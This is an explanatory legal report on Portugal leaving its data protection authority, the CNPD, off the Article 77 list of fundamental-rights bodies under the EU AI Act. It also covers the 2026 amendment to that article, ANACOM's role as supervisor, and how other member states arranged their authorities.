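# Portugal's data protection authority (CNPD) and the fundamental-rights authorities under Article 77 of the EU AI Act

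## Did Portugal name the CNPD as a fundamental-rights authority under the AI Act?

Portugal did not name its data protection authority, the Comissão Nacional de Proteção de Dados (CNPD), as a fundamental-rights authority under the EU AI Act. Article 77 of the Act gives certain national bodies access to information about AI systems that may affect fundamental rights. Every member state had to publish a list of these bodies by 2 November 2024. Portugal published a list of 14 bodies that did not include the CNPD, and the CNPD was still missing from the government's *List of authorities supervising the protection of fundamental rights under Article 77* on 11 November 2026.

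The CNPD's absence from Portugal's list is surprising, because the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in EU law and AI systems that rank job applicants or score borrowers use personal data. Most other member states included their data protection authority on their lists.

### Terms and institutions

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026 through a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI, an approach the Portuguese government calls a risk-based model on its *AI Act* page. It bans some uses and places the strictest duties on high-risk AI systems.

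Article 77 concerns the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

The Act also distinguishes the provider of a system, which develops it or puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it in its own activity. The Council of Europe's *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination* describes a Portuguese case in which the airline TAP used an algorithm in 2021 to select up to 500 employees for dismissal. The criteria included productivity, absenteeism and cost, but TAP did not disclose how they were weighted. Two years later, 23 of the workers won their case in the Lisbon Labour Court, which held that the airline had broken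 the law by dismissing them collectively. If an airline did the same today with an AI system, it would be the deployer, the firm that built the system would be the provider, and the use would fall under employment in Annex III.

A market surveillance authority checks whether AI systems comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, such an authority can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, request corrective measures and impose penalties, and anyone who suspects an infringement can complain to it. An Article 77 body continues to enforce the law it already enforced, such as labour or equality law, and gains access to information that helps it do so. The Irish Department of Enterprise's *Minister Calleary announces key milestone in the implementation of the EU regulation* described Ireland's list of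 Article 77 bodies as giving them additional powers for carrying out their current responsibilities.

The Provedor de Justiça (2024), Portugal's Ombudsman, describes the CNPD as an independent administrative body that works alongside the Portuguese parliament and enforces data protection law. The CNPD is also the country's supervisory authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data. The Autoridade Nacional de Comunicações (ANACOM), the communications regulator, is on the Article 77 list and is also the government's choice for the separate role of market surveillance authority.

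### The 14 bodies and how Portugal chose them

The list consists of six regulators, six ministerial inspectorates and two police or security bodies.

| Kind | Body | Portuguese name |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | National Communications Authority | Autoridade Nacional de Comunicações (ANACOM) |
| Regulator | Regulatory Authority for the Media | Entidade Reguladora para a Comunicação Social (ERC) |
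| Regulator | Health Regulatory Authority | Entidade Reguladora da Saúde (ERS) |
| Regulator | Energy Services Regulatory Authority | Entidade Reguladora dos Serviços Energéticos (ERSE) |
| Regulator | Food and Economic Safety Authority | Autoridade de Segurança Alimentar e Económica (ASAE) |
| Regulator | Authority for Working Conditions | Autoridade para as Condições do Trabalho (ACT) |
| Inspectorate | Inspectorate-General of Finance | Inspeção-Geral das Finanças (IGF) |
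| Inspectorate | Inspectorate-General of National Defence | Inspeção-Geral da Defesa Nacional (IGDN) |
| Inspectorate | Inspectorate-General of Justice Services | Inspeção-Geral dos Serviços de Justiça (IGSJ) |
| Inspectorate | Inspectorate-General of Internal Administration | Inspeção-Geral da Administração Interna (IGAI) |
| Inspectorate | Inspectorate-General of Education and Science | Inspeção-Geral da Educação e Ciência (IGEC) |
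| Inspectorate | Inspectorate-General of the Ministry of Labour, Solidarity and Social Security | Inspeção-Geral do Ministério do Trabalho, Solidariedade e Segurança Social (IGMTSSS) |
| Police or security | Judiciary Police | Polícia Judiciária (PJ) |
| Police or security | National Security Office | Gabinete Nacional de Segurança (GNS) |

The choice followed an analysis by a working group on AI, which also monitors how Portugal implements the AI Act. The group belongs to the Council for Digital in Administration, which Portugal set up in 2024. Egídio describes this process in *Who protects fundamental rights from high-risk AI systems in Portugal?*, a post for the Lisbon Public Law Research Centre, and adds that ANACOM coordinates the other 13 authorities so that they take a common approach. Neither Egídio nor the government's page gives the criteria the group applied.

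Coordination may be difficult. In Mondaq's *AI should be used where it can really differentiate a competitive economy*, the lawyer Luís Neto Galvão also mentions fourteen entities under ANACOM's coordination and warns that Portuguese regulators often coordinate little. The Council of Europe found no structured channels between the bodies that govern AI in Portugal and the institutions with a human rights or equality mandate.

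### The evidence that the CNPD is absent

The best evidence is two dated copies of the government's own page. The copy from 1 May 2026 is titled *List of entities overseeing the protection of fundamental rights under Article 77*, is marked as updated on 30 November 2025, and has the bodies' names in Portuguese. The copy from 11 November 2026 has the names in English. Both contain the same 14 bodies in the same order.

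Both versions of the government's page present the list as the one Portugal submitted on time in 2024, so the page might not have been updated if Portugal added an authority later. But member states must keep their lists up to date, and an addition should also appear in the Commission's consolidated list of the authorities that all member states have identified, which it updates continuously. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks national implementation of the Act, reported 14 Portuguese authorities in that list. The count doesn't include names, so Portugal could in principle have swapped one body for another, but this is very unlikely because the government's page had identical names six weeks before the count and five months after it.

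Older accounts match. Egídio, writing before August 2025, named the same 14 authorities. Euronews (2025) gave Portugal's total as 14 in May 2025, and PrivacyEngine's *AI Act Authority Tracker*, a compliance vendor's directory with information from mid-July 2025, lists the same names. All of these probably go back to a single notification, so they add little independent confirmation, but their dates span two years in which the list did not change.

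All this evidence comes from the government and outside observers, not the CNPD. That matters little for whether Portugal named the CNPD, because member states name the authorities.

### Sources that seem to give the CNPD the role

The CNPD's mention in CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Portugal*, a law firm's guide, is not evidence that Portugal designated it under Article 77, though it may appear to be. The guide lists the CNPD among the authorities that ANACOM coordinates with, in the CNPD's case on data protection matters. The same sentence also lists the central bank, Banco de Portugal, and the securities regulator, CMVM, neither of which is on the Article 77 list.

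The CNPD once had a role, unrelated to Article 77, in supervising a different EU law on digital services. ECO News' *Government misses deadline to appoint artificial intelligence regulator* (2025) reports that earlier decisions had involved the CNPD and the media regulator in that work, and that in July 2025 the government approved a bill to concentrate it in ANACOM.

The error more likely comes from confusion with Luxembourg, whose data protection authority, the Commission nationale pour la protection des données, is also called the CNPD. Luxembourg's CNPD is on that country's list of Article 77 authorities, but Portugal's CNPD is not on Portugal's list. The European Commission's page also gives Luxembourg's CNPD as the country's contact point for market surveillance, pending final adoption of the national decision.

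Directories also warrant some caution. The best known is from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Pliauškaitė's *EU AI Act Regulatory Directory* covers all three kinds of national authority, using public information as of early January 2026, but only members can read its country entries. Because it compiles what governments have published, an entry listing Portugal's CNPD as a fundamental-rights authority would need an official Portuguese document to support it. Compilers also make mistakes, as in PrivacyEngine's tracker, which repeats Ireland's nine fundamental-rights bodies under the Hungarian accreditation authority.

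### What other countries did

Member states interpreted the task very differently. Six months after the deadline, 25 of the 27 had named a total of 210 authorities, about eight each, according to the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2025). The Future of Life Institute's figures for June 2026 range from one authority each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain. Portugal named 14, the fifth-longest list in the Union, so the government did not leave out the CNPD to keep the list short.

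Hungary lists only its data protection authority. The Spanish Data Protection Agency comes first on Spain's official list, in AESIA's *Authorities protecting fundamental rights*. Bulgaria's nine bodies include its data protection authority and its Ombudsman, and Austria's list also includes its data protection authority. Germany named the most data protection authorities. In PrivacyEngine's tracker, 18 of its 20 bodies are federal or state data protection authorities, and the other two are anti-discrimination offices. Malta's data protection commissioner is both an Article 77 body and a market surveillance authority (IDPC, 2025).

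Portugal is not the only country to leave out its data protection authority. Latvia named only its Ombudsman, and the four Lithuanian bodies in PrivacyEngine's tracker do not include the data protection authority. But both countries chose institutions that mainly deal with individual rights. Lithuania's four include an equal opportunities ombudsperson and a children's rights ombudsperson. Portugal also left out its Ombudsman and its equality bodies. The Council of Europe criticised this omission in a summary that draws on work by the Portuguese expert Eduardo dos Santos. It raised doubts about how people who suffer algorithmic discrimination would obtain redress, and recommended that Portugal add fundamental-rights and equality bodies to the list. It did not name the CNPD in that criticism, but a related recommendation was for formal cooperation between equality, data protection and consumer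 protection authorities until Portugal makes the additions.

A country's list can change after notification. Euronews reported in May 2025 that Spain had 22 bodies, but the Commission's list a year later had 20. A Commission spokesperson also told Euronews in 2025 that the Commission was working with member states towards a consistent understanding of which bodies they should designate, which suggests that there was none when Portugal made its choice.

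### The missing explanation

No official reason for leaving out the CNPD has surfaced. What follows is inference from the list itself and from the surrounding events.

The CNPD appears to have the powers expected of an Article 77 body, so a lack of them is a poor explanation for Portugal not naming it. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Austrian government's guidance, describes such a body as one with supervisory or enforcement powers in the area of fundamental rights, derived from national legislation. A Portuguese statute governs the CNPD's organisation and operation, and ILN, a network of law firms, says the authority's task under the GDPR is to monitor the regulation's application in order to defend fundamental rights and freedoms.

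The working group appears to have chosen the 14 bodies on the list sector by sector. Many of them are responsible for a field that Annex III also covers: the labour authority and the labour ministry's inspectorate for employment, the education inspectorate for schools and universities, the justice inspectorate for the courts' services, and the health and energy regulators for essential services. This method would tend to miss institutions whose mandates cover every sector, such as the CNPD, the Ombudsman and the equality bodies. Biometrics does not fit this explanation as well. It is the first area in Annex III and has no obvious sectoral supervisor in Portugal, so a group working through the annex line by line might have been expected to think of the CNPD there.

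Another possible reading, that the government wanted to gather digital supervision in ANACOM at the CNPD's expense, fits the dates badly. The July 2025 bill on digital services, which ECO News says took some people completely by surprise, gives this reading some support, but Portugal had settled its Article 77 list about nine months earlier. The media regulator has also been on that list throughout, even though it stood to lose its digital services role under the same bill.

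## What does Article 77 allow, and must a body be on the list to use it?

Article 77 bodies can obtain information and documents that exist because of the AI Act. Since July 2026 they have had to request this material from a market surveillance authority, but the original text let them ask companies directly. The CNPD probably doesn't need to be on Portugal's list to make a request, because Article 77 gives the power to any public body that supervises or enforces EU law protecting fundamental rights. But no provision deals with a body that a government has left off its list, and the Commission has not settled the question. Even for listed bodies, the power will have limited use until 2 December 2027, when the main duties to document Annex III systems begin.

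### The procedure in the 2024 text

The European Commission's *Article 77* page still displays the 2024 text, with a notice that the Digital Omnibus on AI has amended it. Under paragraph 1 of that text, an Article 77 body could request any documentation that existed under the Act about a high-risk AI system in Annex III, but only if it needed the documentation to fulfil its mandate effectively and stayed within its jurisdiction. A labour inspectorate investigating whether a hiring system discriminates against older applicants would meet both conditions, but it probably would not meet them if it asked about a bank's credit-scoring system.

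*Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, a legal commentary by Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025), gives two examples of such documentation: the technical documentation that a provider must draw up before a system goes on the market, and the logs in which a system automatically records events. Paragraph 1 did not limit whom a body could ask. In its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, one of Ireland's Article 77 bodies, therefore read it as allowing direct requests to providers and deployers. The body only had to inform the market surveillance authority of its request.

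If the documentation is not enough to establish whether someone has infringed fundamental-rights law, paragraph 3 allows the body to ask the market surveillance authority to test the system. The body must give reasons for this request, which paragraph 1 does not require when it asks for documents. The authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and closely involve the body. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler point out that paragraph 3 does not specify the kind of testing, so a body could perhaps request any kind. According to IHREC, a draft of revised Commission guidance interpreted close involvement as consulting the body on the test plan, sharing detailed results with it and having a contact point there during the test. IHREC wanted the body to take part at every stage and asked for time limits.

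Paragraph 4 requires the body to keep the information it receives confidential under Article 78, which protects trade secrets, intellectual property and security interests, among other things. If police, border, migration or asylum authorities use the system and disclosure would endanger public or national security interests, the information cannot be disclosed until the authority that supplied it and the deployer have been consulted. *Αρχές για τα θεμελιώδη δικαιώματα άρθρου 77 του Κανονισμού για την ΤΝ* (Γυφτοκώστα, 2025), the Greek-language study from Homo Digitalis, treats this consultation as effectively a requirement for approval. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler warn that confidentiality may also stop a body from discussing important findings with civil society groups.

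### The procedure since July 2026

The EU replaced the right to demand documents directly from a provider or deployer before any body could use it. Article 113 sets 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application, and none of its exceptions covers Article 77. The Digital Omnibus rewrote Article 77(1) on 27 July 2026, six days earlier.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amends Article 77 so that a body now sends its request to the relevant market surveillance authority. New paragraph 1a requires that authority to grant access without undue delay and, where necessary, to obtain the material from the provider or deployer. New paragraph 1b requires the authority and the body to cooperate closely and give each other the assistance they need, including by exchanging information. The necessity and jurisdiction tests remain, and the paragraphs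 on the list, testing and confidentiality are unchanged.

Paragraph 1 also no longer mentions high-risk systems or Annex III. A provider can claim that a system in an Annex III field is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a limited task, but must document that assessment. Under the 2024 text, Article 77 did not cover systems classified as not high-risk in this way. A body can now request the provider's assessment, once the duty to write it applies. Testing under paragraph 3 remains available only for high-risk systems.

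### What rights bodies gained and lost

Removing the restriction to high-risk systems is a real gain. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler had criticised the restriction because general-purpose AI can also threaten fundamental rights, and IHREC welcomed its removal. Bodies can now request information as well as documentation, and receive it in an electronic, machine-readable format. An authority now also has a legal duty to obtain the material for them, so they no longer have to deal with an uncooperative company alone.

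The body loses control over the request. The market surveillance authority must grant access "subject to the conditions specified in this Article", and one condition is that the body needs the material, so the authority can question that need. It can also take a long time. IHREC feared that market surveillance authorities would become gatekeepers who could delay or filter information.

Some governments made similar objections during the negotiations. The Council of the EU's *(Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) compiles comments from 21 member states on a draft. Latvia warned of delays, filtering and dependence on the capacity of market surveillance authorities. Austria argued that the change simplified nothing, because companies would always have to deal with two authorities instead of one. It also worried that a market surveillance authority might have to carry out inspections for, say, a consumer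 authority investigating advertising. Portugal was one of the 21 but did not comment on Article 77. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus and Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025) records that Portugal had also sent comments in an earlier round, so its silence on Article 77 in this one is weak evidence of indifference.

Latvia wanted Article 77 to state that bodies keep any power they already have to request information directly from companies. The European Parliament and Council of the EU put that assurance in recital 36, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble. The article itself preserves, in more general terms, the bodies' existing "competences, tasks, powers and independence". The recital and the article together leave little doubt that the powers under Article 77 add to a body's other powers rather than replace them.

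Losing direct access under Article 77 therefore matters more to a body whose other investigative powers are weak. A data protection authority can already demand information under the GDPR and would mainly use Article 77 to get material that those powers do not cover. An equality body with weak investigative powers under national law has no such alternative.

It is less clear how Article 77 applies to systems supervised by the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The Digital Omnibus made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider, or another firm in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office also supervises AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise an unrelated company that only uses such a system, but a body that needs the provider's documents may have to get them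 through the AI Office.

Austria asked for an explicit rule that the AI Office must supply information to Article 77 bodies, but the final text doesn't include one. Still, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority and, according to recital 33, the responsibilities too, so the better reading is that it must answer these bodies' requests. However, information the AI Office collects with its new investigative powers may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. The AI Office could cite this rule to refuse a body that wants the material for a GDPR case, although giving such bodies access is itself one of the Act's purposes. The EDPB and EDPS, the EU-level data protection board and supervisor, had asked for close coordination with data protection authorities where systems under the AI Office create risks to privacy.

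### What market surveillance authorities must do unprompted

An Article 77 body can only ask about a system if it suspects a problem. Providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority but have no equivalent duty towards Article 77 bodies, and Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler wonder whether the bodies' powers will remain hypothetical for that reason. Three other articles partly fill this gap:

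- Under Article 73(7), a market surveillance authority that receives a notification related to a serious incident must inform the Article 77 bodies.
- Under Article 79(2), an authority that identifies a risk to fundamental rights from an AI system must inform the relevant bodies and cooperate fully with them. The companies involved must cooperate too, as necessary.
- Under Article 82(1), an authority that finds a risk to fundamental rights in a high-risk system that complies with the Act must consult the bodies whose mandates cover those rights.

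The third duty matters because a system can meet every requirement of the AI Act and still break other laws. For example, a hiring system might have complete documentation and proper human oversight but still disadvantage women.

The Digital Omnibus did not amend any of these three provisions. But it created a separate reporting line, through which providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office report serious incidents to that office. Most of Article 73, including paragraph 7, applies to these reports with the necessary adaptations, so the AI Office should inform the Article 77 bodies. The Act sets no deadlines for contacting the bodies. IHREC proposed informing them of a serious incident on the same or the next working day.

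### What documents exist before December 2027

Article 77 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it gives access only to material that exists under the AI Act, and there is little so far. The Digital Omnibus postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems, set requirements for them and list the duties of their providers and deployers. These sections apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation.

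Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require the provider of a hiring or credit-scoring system to write technical documentation, or the deployer to keep logs. Some companies will prepare early, but a body that requests the documents before then may find that none exist. For the same reason, the provisions that cover only high-risk systems, including those on testing and on compliant systems that pose a risk, will have little effect until that date.

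Article 77 still has some uses in the meantime. The Act's original bans on certain AI practices have applied since February 2025, and most of its transparency rules since August 2026. If a market surveillance authority investigates a suspected breach of either, it will gather information that an Article 77 body can request. Article 79(2) also covers prohibited systems and systems that break the transparency rules, so the authority may have to contact the body without waiting for a request.

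Some documents may never exist, because the amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the new rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly. According to Recital 39, one unit sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore keep selling an unchanged recruitment system after December 2027 without producing the documentation. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

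### Can an unlisted body use Article 77?

Paragraph 1 gives the power to national public bodies that supervise or enforce EU law protecting fundamental rights. Paragraph 2 requires each member state to identify "the public authorities or bodies referred to in paragraph 1" and to publish a list of them. The question for the CNPD is whether the list creates the power or only records who has it.

The wording suggests that the list only records which bodies have the power. A government can identify the bodies in paragraph 1 only if that paragraph already determines which bodies they are. The paragraphs on testing and confidentiality also refer to the bodies in paragraph 1 and not to the list, as does Article 79(2). Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler say paragraph 2 is meant to make public which bodies the article covers. The European Data Protection Supervisor has to publish a similar list for the EU's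 own institutions, and its *Artificial Intelligence Act* page describes that list as one of bodies "falling within the scope of Article 77(1)".

Commission staff took a similar view in an interpretative note on the lists, which Γυφτοκώστα reprints. Bertuzzi (2024), in *European Commission clarifies fundamental rights supervisors' role under EU's AI Act*, reported on the note in October 2024, less than three weeks before the deadline. According to the note, the powers "stem directly from the AI Act", so member states need no legislation to confer them. Private bodies and purely advisory ones do not qualify. The staff listed data protection authorities first among the types of body they expected to qualify, and Γυφτοκώστα counted 21 countries that had named their data protection authorities by May 2025. As a data protection authority, the CNPD very clearly qualifies.

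If only listed bodies could use Article 77, a government could also disable the power by not listing any. Paolucci points out in *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act* that Italy missed the November 2024 deadline for doing so. On that reading, no Italian authority could have used the power until the government acted. It would be especially odd for a data protection authority to depend on the government in this way, because EU law requires such authorities to be independent.

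There is still a case that the CNPD must be on the list first. The same staff note says member states "must designate an initial list" of existing bodies, and designation normally means a formal act with legal effect. Austria's government appears to understand it that way, since Digital Austria explains that countries must designate the bodies, which will then be able to use Article 77. IHREC also wrote that designation expands what equality bodies can do. Γυφτοκώστα goes further and calls appointing these bodies a choice for each member state, which is hard to reconcile with the clear instruction in paragraph 2.

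The better argument for this reading is practical. Paragraph 1 is vague, and Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler find it unclear whether it covers bodies that exist only under national law. Before a market surveillance authority hands over a company's trade secrets, it needs to know who is entitled to them, and it can check a published list. But the list can serve that purpose without creating the power. A listed body could use its listing as proof of its status, while an unlisted one would have to show that it meets the conditions in paragraph 1, which the CNPD could do easily.

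On balance, the view that the CNPD already holds the power without being listed is considerably stronger. The 2026 amendment slightly strengthens it, because the legislators did not make listing a condition when they rewrote paragraph 1, even though recital 36 mentions a need to clarify which bodies benefit from Article 77.

However, no authoritative text confirms this view. The interpretative note is a staff document that does not cover omitted bodies, and IHREC's comments on the draft revision do not mention the issue. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler foresaw that some countries would leave out bodies that belong on their lists and wondered whether the Commission would intervene, but they did not consider what an omitted body could do in the meantime. They cite no court ruling on the point, and courts have had little time to rule because Article 77 began to apply only in August 2026.

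Whatever the list's legal effect, it matters more in practice since the amendment. Every request now goes through a market surveillance authority, which could refuse the CNPD because it is not listed. The CNPD would then have to challenge the refusal. An authority that relies on the list to decide whom to inform about a serious incident would not contact the CNPD, which might never learn that there was anything to request.

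## Who supervises the AI Act in Portugal, and does the law require a role for the CNPD?

The Portuguese government has chosen ANACOM to supervise the AI Act, but no legal act appointing it has been found. EU law does not require Portugal to give the CNPD a role. However, Article 74(8) of the Act requires the supervisor of high-risk AI in policing, migration and border control, justice and elections to be a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions. It is uncertain whether ANACOM meets them.

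### The three roles and the missed deadline

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority. A country that names several must make one its single point of contact for the public, the EU and other member states. Each country also needs a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that test, inspect and certify AI systems. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Act requires outside certification only in some cases, such as certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need an independent safety check.

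Portugal missed the deadline. ECO News asked the Ministry of State Reform, which oversees AI in Portugal, which supervisor the government had chosen, but had received no answer by 25 August 2025. Most of the EU was also late, and ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) counted only seven member states that had named a supervisor by 3 September. The ministry said that the AI Board, on which all member states sit, had postponed a meeting because most of them were behind schedule.

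On 19 September 2025 the government announced that ANACOM would be both the market surveillance authority and the single point of contact. The Future of Life Institute's overview still listed no notifying authority for Portugal on 17 June 2026. By then nine member states had designated both kinds of authority, six had designated neither, and the other 12, including Portugal, had designated only one.

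### Has Portugal formally appointed ANACOM?

Law firms describe the September 2025 decision differently. CMS writes that Portugal "formally designated" ANACOM. Andersen, in its note *AI Act*, also calls the decision a designation and tells companies to expect audits and possible sanctions. Neither firm cites a decree-law, cabinet resolution or other legal act, though CMS does link to a news report from the day of the announcement. Bird & Bird, in its guide, says only that the government confirmed ANACOM "will be" the national authority. The Future of Life Institute calls the decision an announcement by the Secretary of State for Digitalisation.

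The more cautious wording is probably right, because the government later treated the matter as unfinished. On 4 December 2025 it approved a National AI Agenda, which appeared in the official journal a month later as the Presidência do Conselho de Ministros' *Resolução do Conselho de Ministros n.º 2/2026* (2026). One of the agenda's 32 initiatives is to define the competent authorities for the AI Act, how they will coordinate and the penalties for breaking it, with work starting in the first half of 2026. The government may have considered ANACOM's position settled and meant only the remaining authorities, though the agenda does not say so. It mentions ANACOM only as a partner in writing a compliance guide and in a public campaign on AI literacy, and it gives the CNPD no task.

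In a 15 April 2026 copy of the European Commission's list of single points of contact, the entry for Portugal is blank. This is weak evidence that Portugal had not designated one, since the entries for Denmark and Malta are also blank and both countries had designated theirs.

No decree-law, bill or notification to the Commission appointing ANACOM has been found, nor has a CNPD opinion on the appointment. The most recent dated account of ANACOM's status is from the Future of Life Institute in June 2026, so a later legal act may exist.

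The missing legal act matters because the AI Act leaves each country to set its own rules on penalties. A 2025 guide to AI law by the Portuguese law firm VdA said that Portugal should have adopted an implementing act by 2 August 2025. Without one, ANACOM can prepare for its role and talk to companies but would have difficulty fining them, so Andersen's warning about sanctions was premature.

Portugal was also late with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms and other internet intermediaries. The DSA had applied in full since February 2024, but Portugal's implementing law, Law 12-A/2026, only took effect on 16 April 2026. Lomba, Cunha Pinto and Ventura (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, note that in practice the Portuguese law mainly strengthened the powers to supervise, investigate and punish, since companies already had duties under the DSA. By the time the law took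 effect, the Commission had opened infringement proceedings against Portugal, according to Chambers' *Information Technology 2026* (2026). The Commission has warned that it may also open proceedings against countries that fail to designate a market surveillance authority under the AI Act.

### What Article 74(8) requires

Most of the AI Act lets governments choose their own supervisors. Article 74(8) is an exception for uses in which the state has power over individuals. It covers three areas of Annex III in full:

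- law enforcement, for example AI that assesses how reliable a piece of evidence is
- migration, asylum and border control, for example AI that helps examine asylum applications
- the administration of justice and democratic processes, for example AI that helps judges research the law or that is meant to influence how people vote

It also covers biometric systems, such as facial recognition, when authorities use them for these purposes. It does not cover hiring, education, credit or critical infrastructure.

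For the uses it covers, a member state has two options. It can designate its data protection authority, or it can designate another authority under the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU law on how police and criminal justice authorities handle personal data. Those articles set out what makes a data protection supervisor independent:

- Article 41 requires the supervisor to be an independent public authority.
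- Article 42 forbids its members to take instructions from anyone, and entitles it to its own staff, sufficient resources and a separate public budget.
- Article 43 requires a transparent appointment by parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body. Members need relevant qualifications, particularly in data protection, and can lose their posts early only for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions for the job.
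- Article 44 requires the country to establish the authority by law and to give its members terms of at least four years.

The CNPD could take on this role without any change to its status, but the government would still have to designate it. Portugal's data protection law, as IT Channel reproduces it, already guarantees the CNPD's independence and its administrative and financial autonomy.

ANACOM's position is less clear. It too is an independent administrative entity with managerial and financial autonomy, and the directive allows the government to appoint a supervisor's members. But ANACOM's expertise is in communications, while Article 43 emphasises data protection. A commentary published by Católica Lisbon also argues that ANACOM's independence in its new responsibilities depends mainly on the will of the government, which had not made clear whether ANACOM should act independently in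 them. If that applies to the AI Act, ANACOM falls short of Article 42 until a law guarantees its independence in this role. Arguably, ANACOM's general status already protects it whatever task it performs. Either way, Article 44 requires a basis in law, which an announcement by a secretary of state does not provide.

Making ANACOM the only supervisor could therefore work for hiring or education, but it is legally doubtful for policing, borders, courts and elections. Portugal could pass a law giving ANACOM the necessary guarantees, or designate the CNPD for these uses and keep ANACOM as coordinator. Designating the CNPD is simpler because it already has those guarantees. The other public bodies with an interest in these areas are poor candidates, because the Judicial Police would probably use such systems itself and ministry inspectorates would struggle to show complete independence from the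 government.

Portugal has no known answer to this problem. Andersen's note names the central bank, the insurance supervisor and the securities regulator as ANACOM's partners but does not mention the CNPD. CMS mentions the CNPD only as a partner on data protection, a much narrower role than supervising police AI under the Act. The gap has had little practical effect so far because the main duties for these systems do not begin until December 2027. If it remains after that, a police force or a supplier could challenge ANACOM's authority to investigate its system.

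### The case for data protection authorities

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, wanted governments to go further than Article 74(8) requires. Its *Declaração 3/2024 sobre o papel das autoridades de proteção de dados* (2024), adopted on 16 July, recommended that member states designate their data protection authorities to supervise all the uses that Article 74(8) covers. It also asked governments to consider them for the rest of Annex III, except in sectors such as finance, where the Act itself prescribes a supervisor. This applied especially to sectors where the use of personal data is likely to affect people's rights. The Board also recommended that these authorities serve as the single points of contact.

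The Board gave several reasons. Data protection authorities have already issued guidance on AI, investigated it and imposed sanctions. EU law already guarantees their independence, and they know about data security and assessing risks to fundamental rights, which the Act expects of its supervisors. The Board also expected the GDPR's assessments of risks to personal data to be closely related to the assessments of effects on fundamental rights that the AI Act requires of some deployers. A company whose AI system falls under both laws would benefit from dealing with one authority.

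The argument for a single point of contact is strong for systems that process personal data. A recruitment company in Portugal must answer to the CNPD whatever the government decides about the AI Act, so choosing ANACOM gives it a second supervisor. The argument is weaker for AI that controls a water network, which may involve little personal data. The Board's recommendation does not bind governments. The Board was also recommending its own members for the job, and it acknowledged that they would need more staff and money.

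### The case for ANACOM

The main argument for a communications regulator is that the AI Act covers many sectors and is largely a law on product safety. The supervisor has to examine technical documentation, organise tests and order companies to correct or withdraw systems, and personal data is only part of its work. Cyprus and Lithuania also designated their communications regulators, Slovenia made its regulator the single point of contact, and Germany, the Czech Republic, Romania and Sweden planned similar arrangements in June 2026.

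ANACOM also supervises online platforms under the DSA. According to Lomba and colleagues, it can demand information from companies, ask a judicial authority to authorise inspections, order a company to end an infringement and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. These powers do not extend to the AI Act, but they give ANACOM experience of similar work. ECO News reported in August 2025 that ANACOM's DSA role was one reason people expected it to get the AI role as well.

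A single lead regulator would also suit the government's wish for simpler rules. The National AI Agenda says that the AI Act, the GDPR and sectoral laws together create a fragmented and sometimes contradictory environment for companies. But companies would still have to comply with all of these laws if ANACOM alone supervised the AI Act.

The government tried and failed to concentrate powers in this way under the DSA. A bill presented to parliament in November 2024 named ANACOM, the media regulator and the CNPD as the competent authorities, according to DataGuidance's *Portugal*. In July 2025 the government approved a different bill that would have made ANACOM the only one. *Portugal establishes ANACOM as the national digital service coordinator* (Costa e Silva, 2026) reports that the law parliament eventually passed returned to three authorities. ANACOM coordinates, but the CNPD enforces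 the bans on using sensitive personal data, such as data on health or religion, to target advertising and on using minors' personal data to target advertising at them.

This law is the best available model for the AI Act in Portugal. It keeps a single coordinator and gives the CNPD specific rules to enforce where personal data is central. A similar law for AI could leave general supervision with ANACOM and have the CNPD supervise the uses in Article 74(8).

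### How Denmark and Malta divided the work

Denmark and Malta already have such arrangements. A Danish law in force since 2 August 2025 made the Agency for Digital Government the notifying authority, the coordinating market surveillance authority and the single point of contact. It also designated the data protection authority and the Court Administration as market surveillance authorities. In Malta, the Digital Innovation Authority leads, and the data protection commissioner is a second market surveillance authority.

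Neither country followed the Board's recommendation to make its data protection authority the single point of contact, but both gave that authority enforcement powers under the Act, which the CNPD lacks. In April 2026, the Netherlands proposed a larger role for its data protection authority, which would coordinate supervision jointly with the digital infrastructure inspectorate.

### What ANACOM's two roles mean for the other listed bodies

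Article 77 requests now go to the market surveillance authority. ANACOM has that role and is also on the Article 77 list, so it would send many of its requests to itself and decide whether it needed the material. In practice it would rarely have to use Article 77, because a market surveillance authority can demand documents directly from companies. Being on the list would help ANACOM mainly with systems that another authority supervises, such as those under the Commission's AI Office.

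The other 13 bodies would depend on ANACOM, which could refuse a request or, if it was short of staff, answer it late. Because ANACOM also coordinates these bodies, it would have considerable influence over their requests and the answers they get. A law could reduce this dependence by setting deadlines for ANACOM's answers and requiring it to explain refusals.

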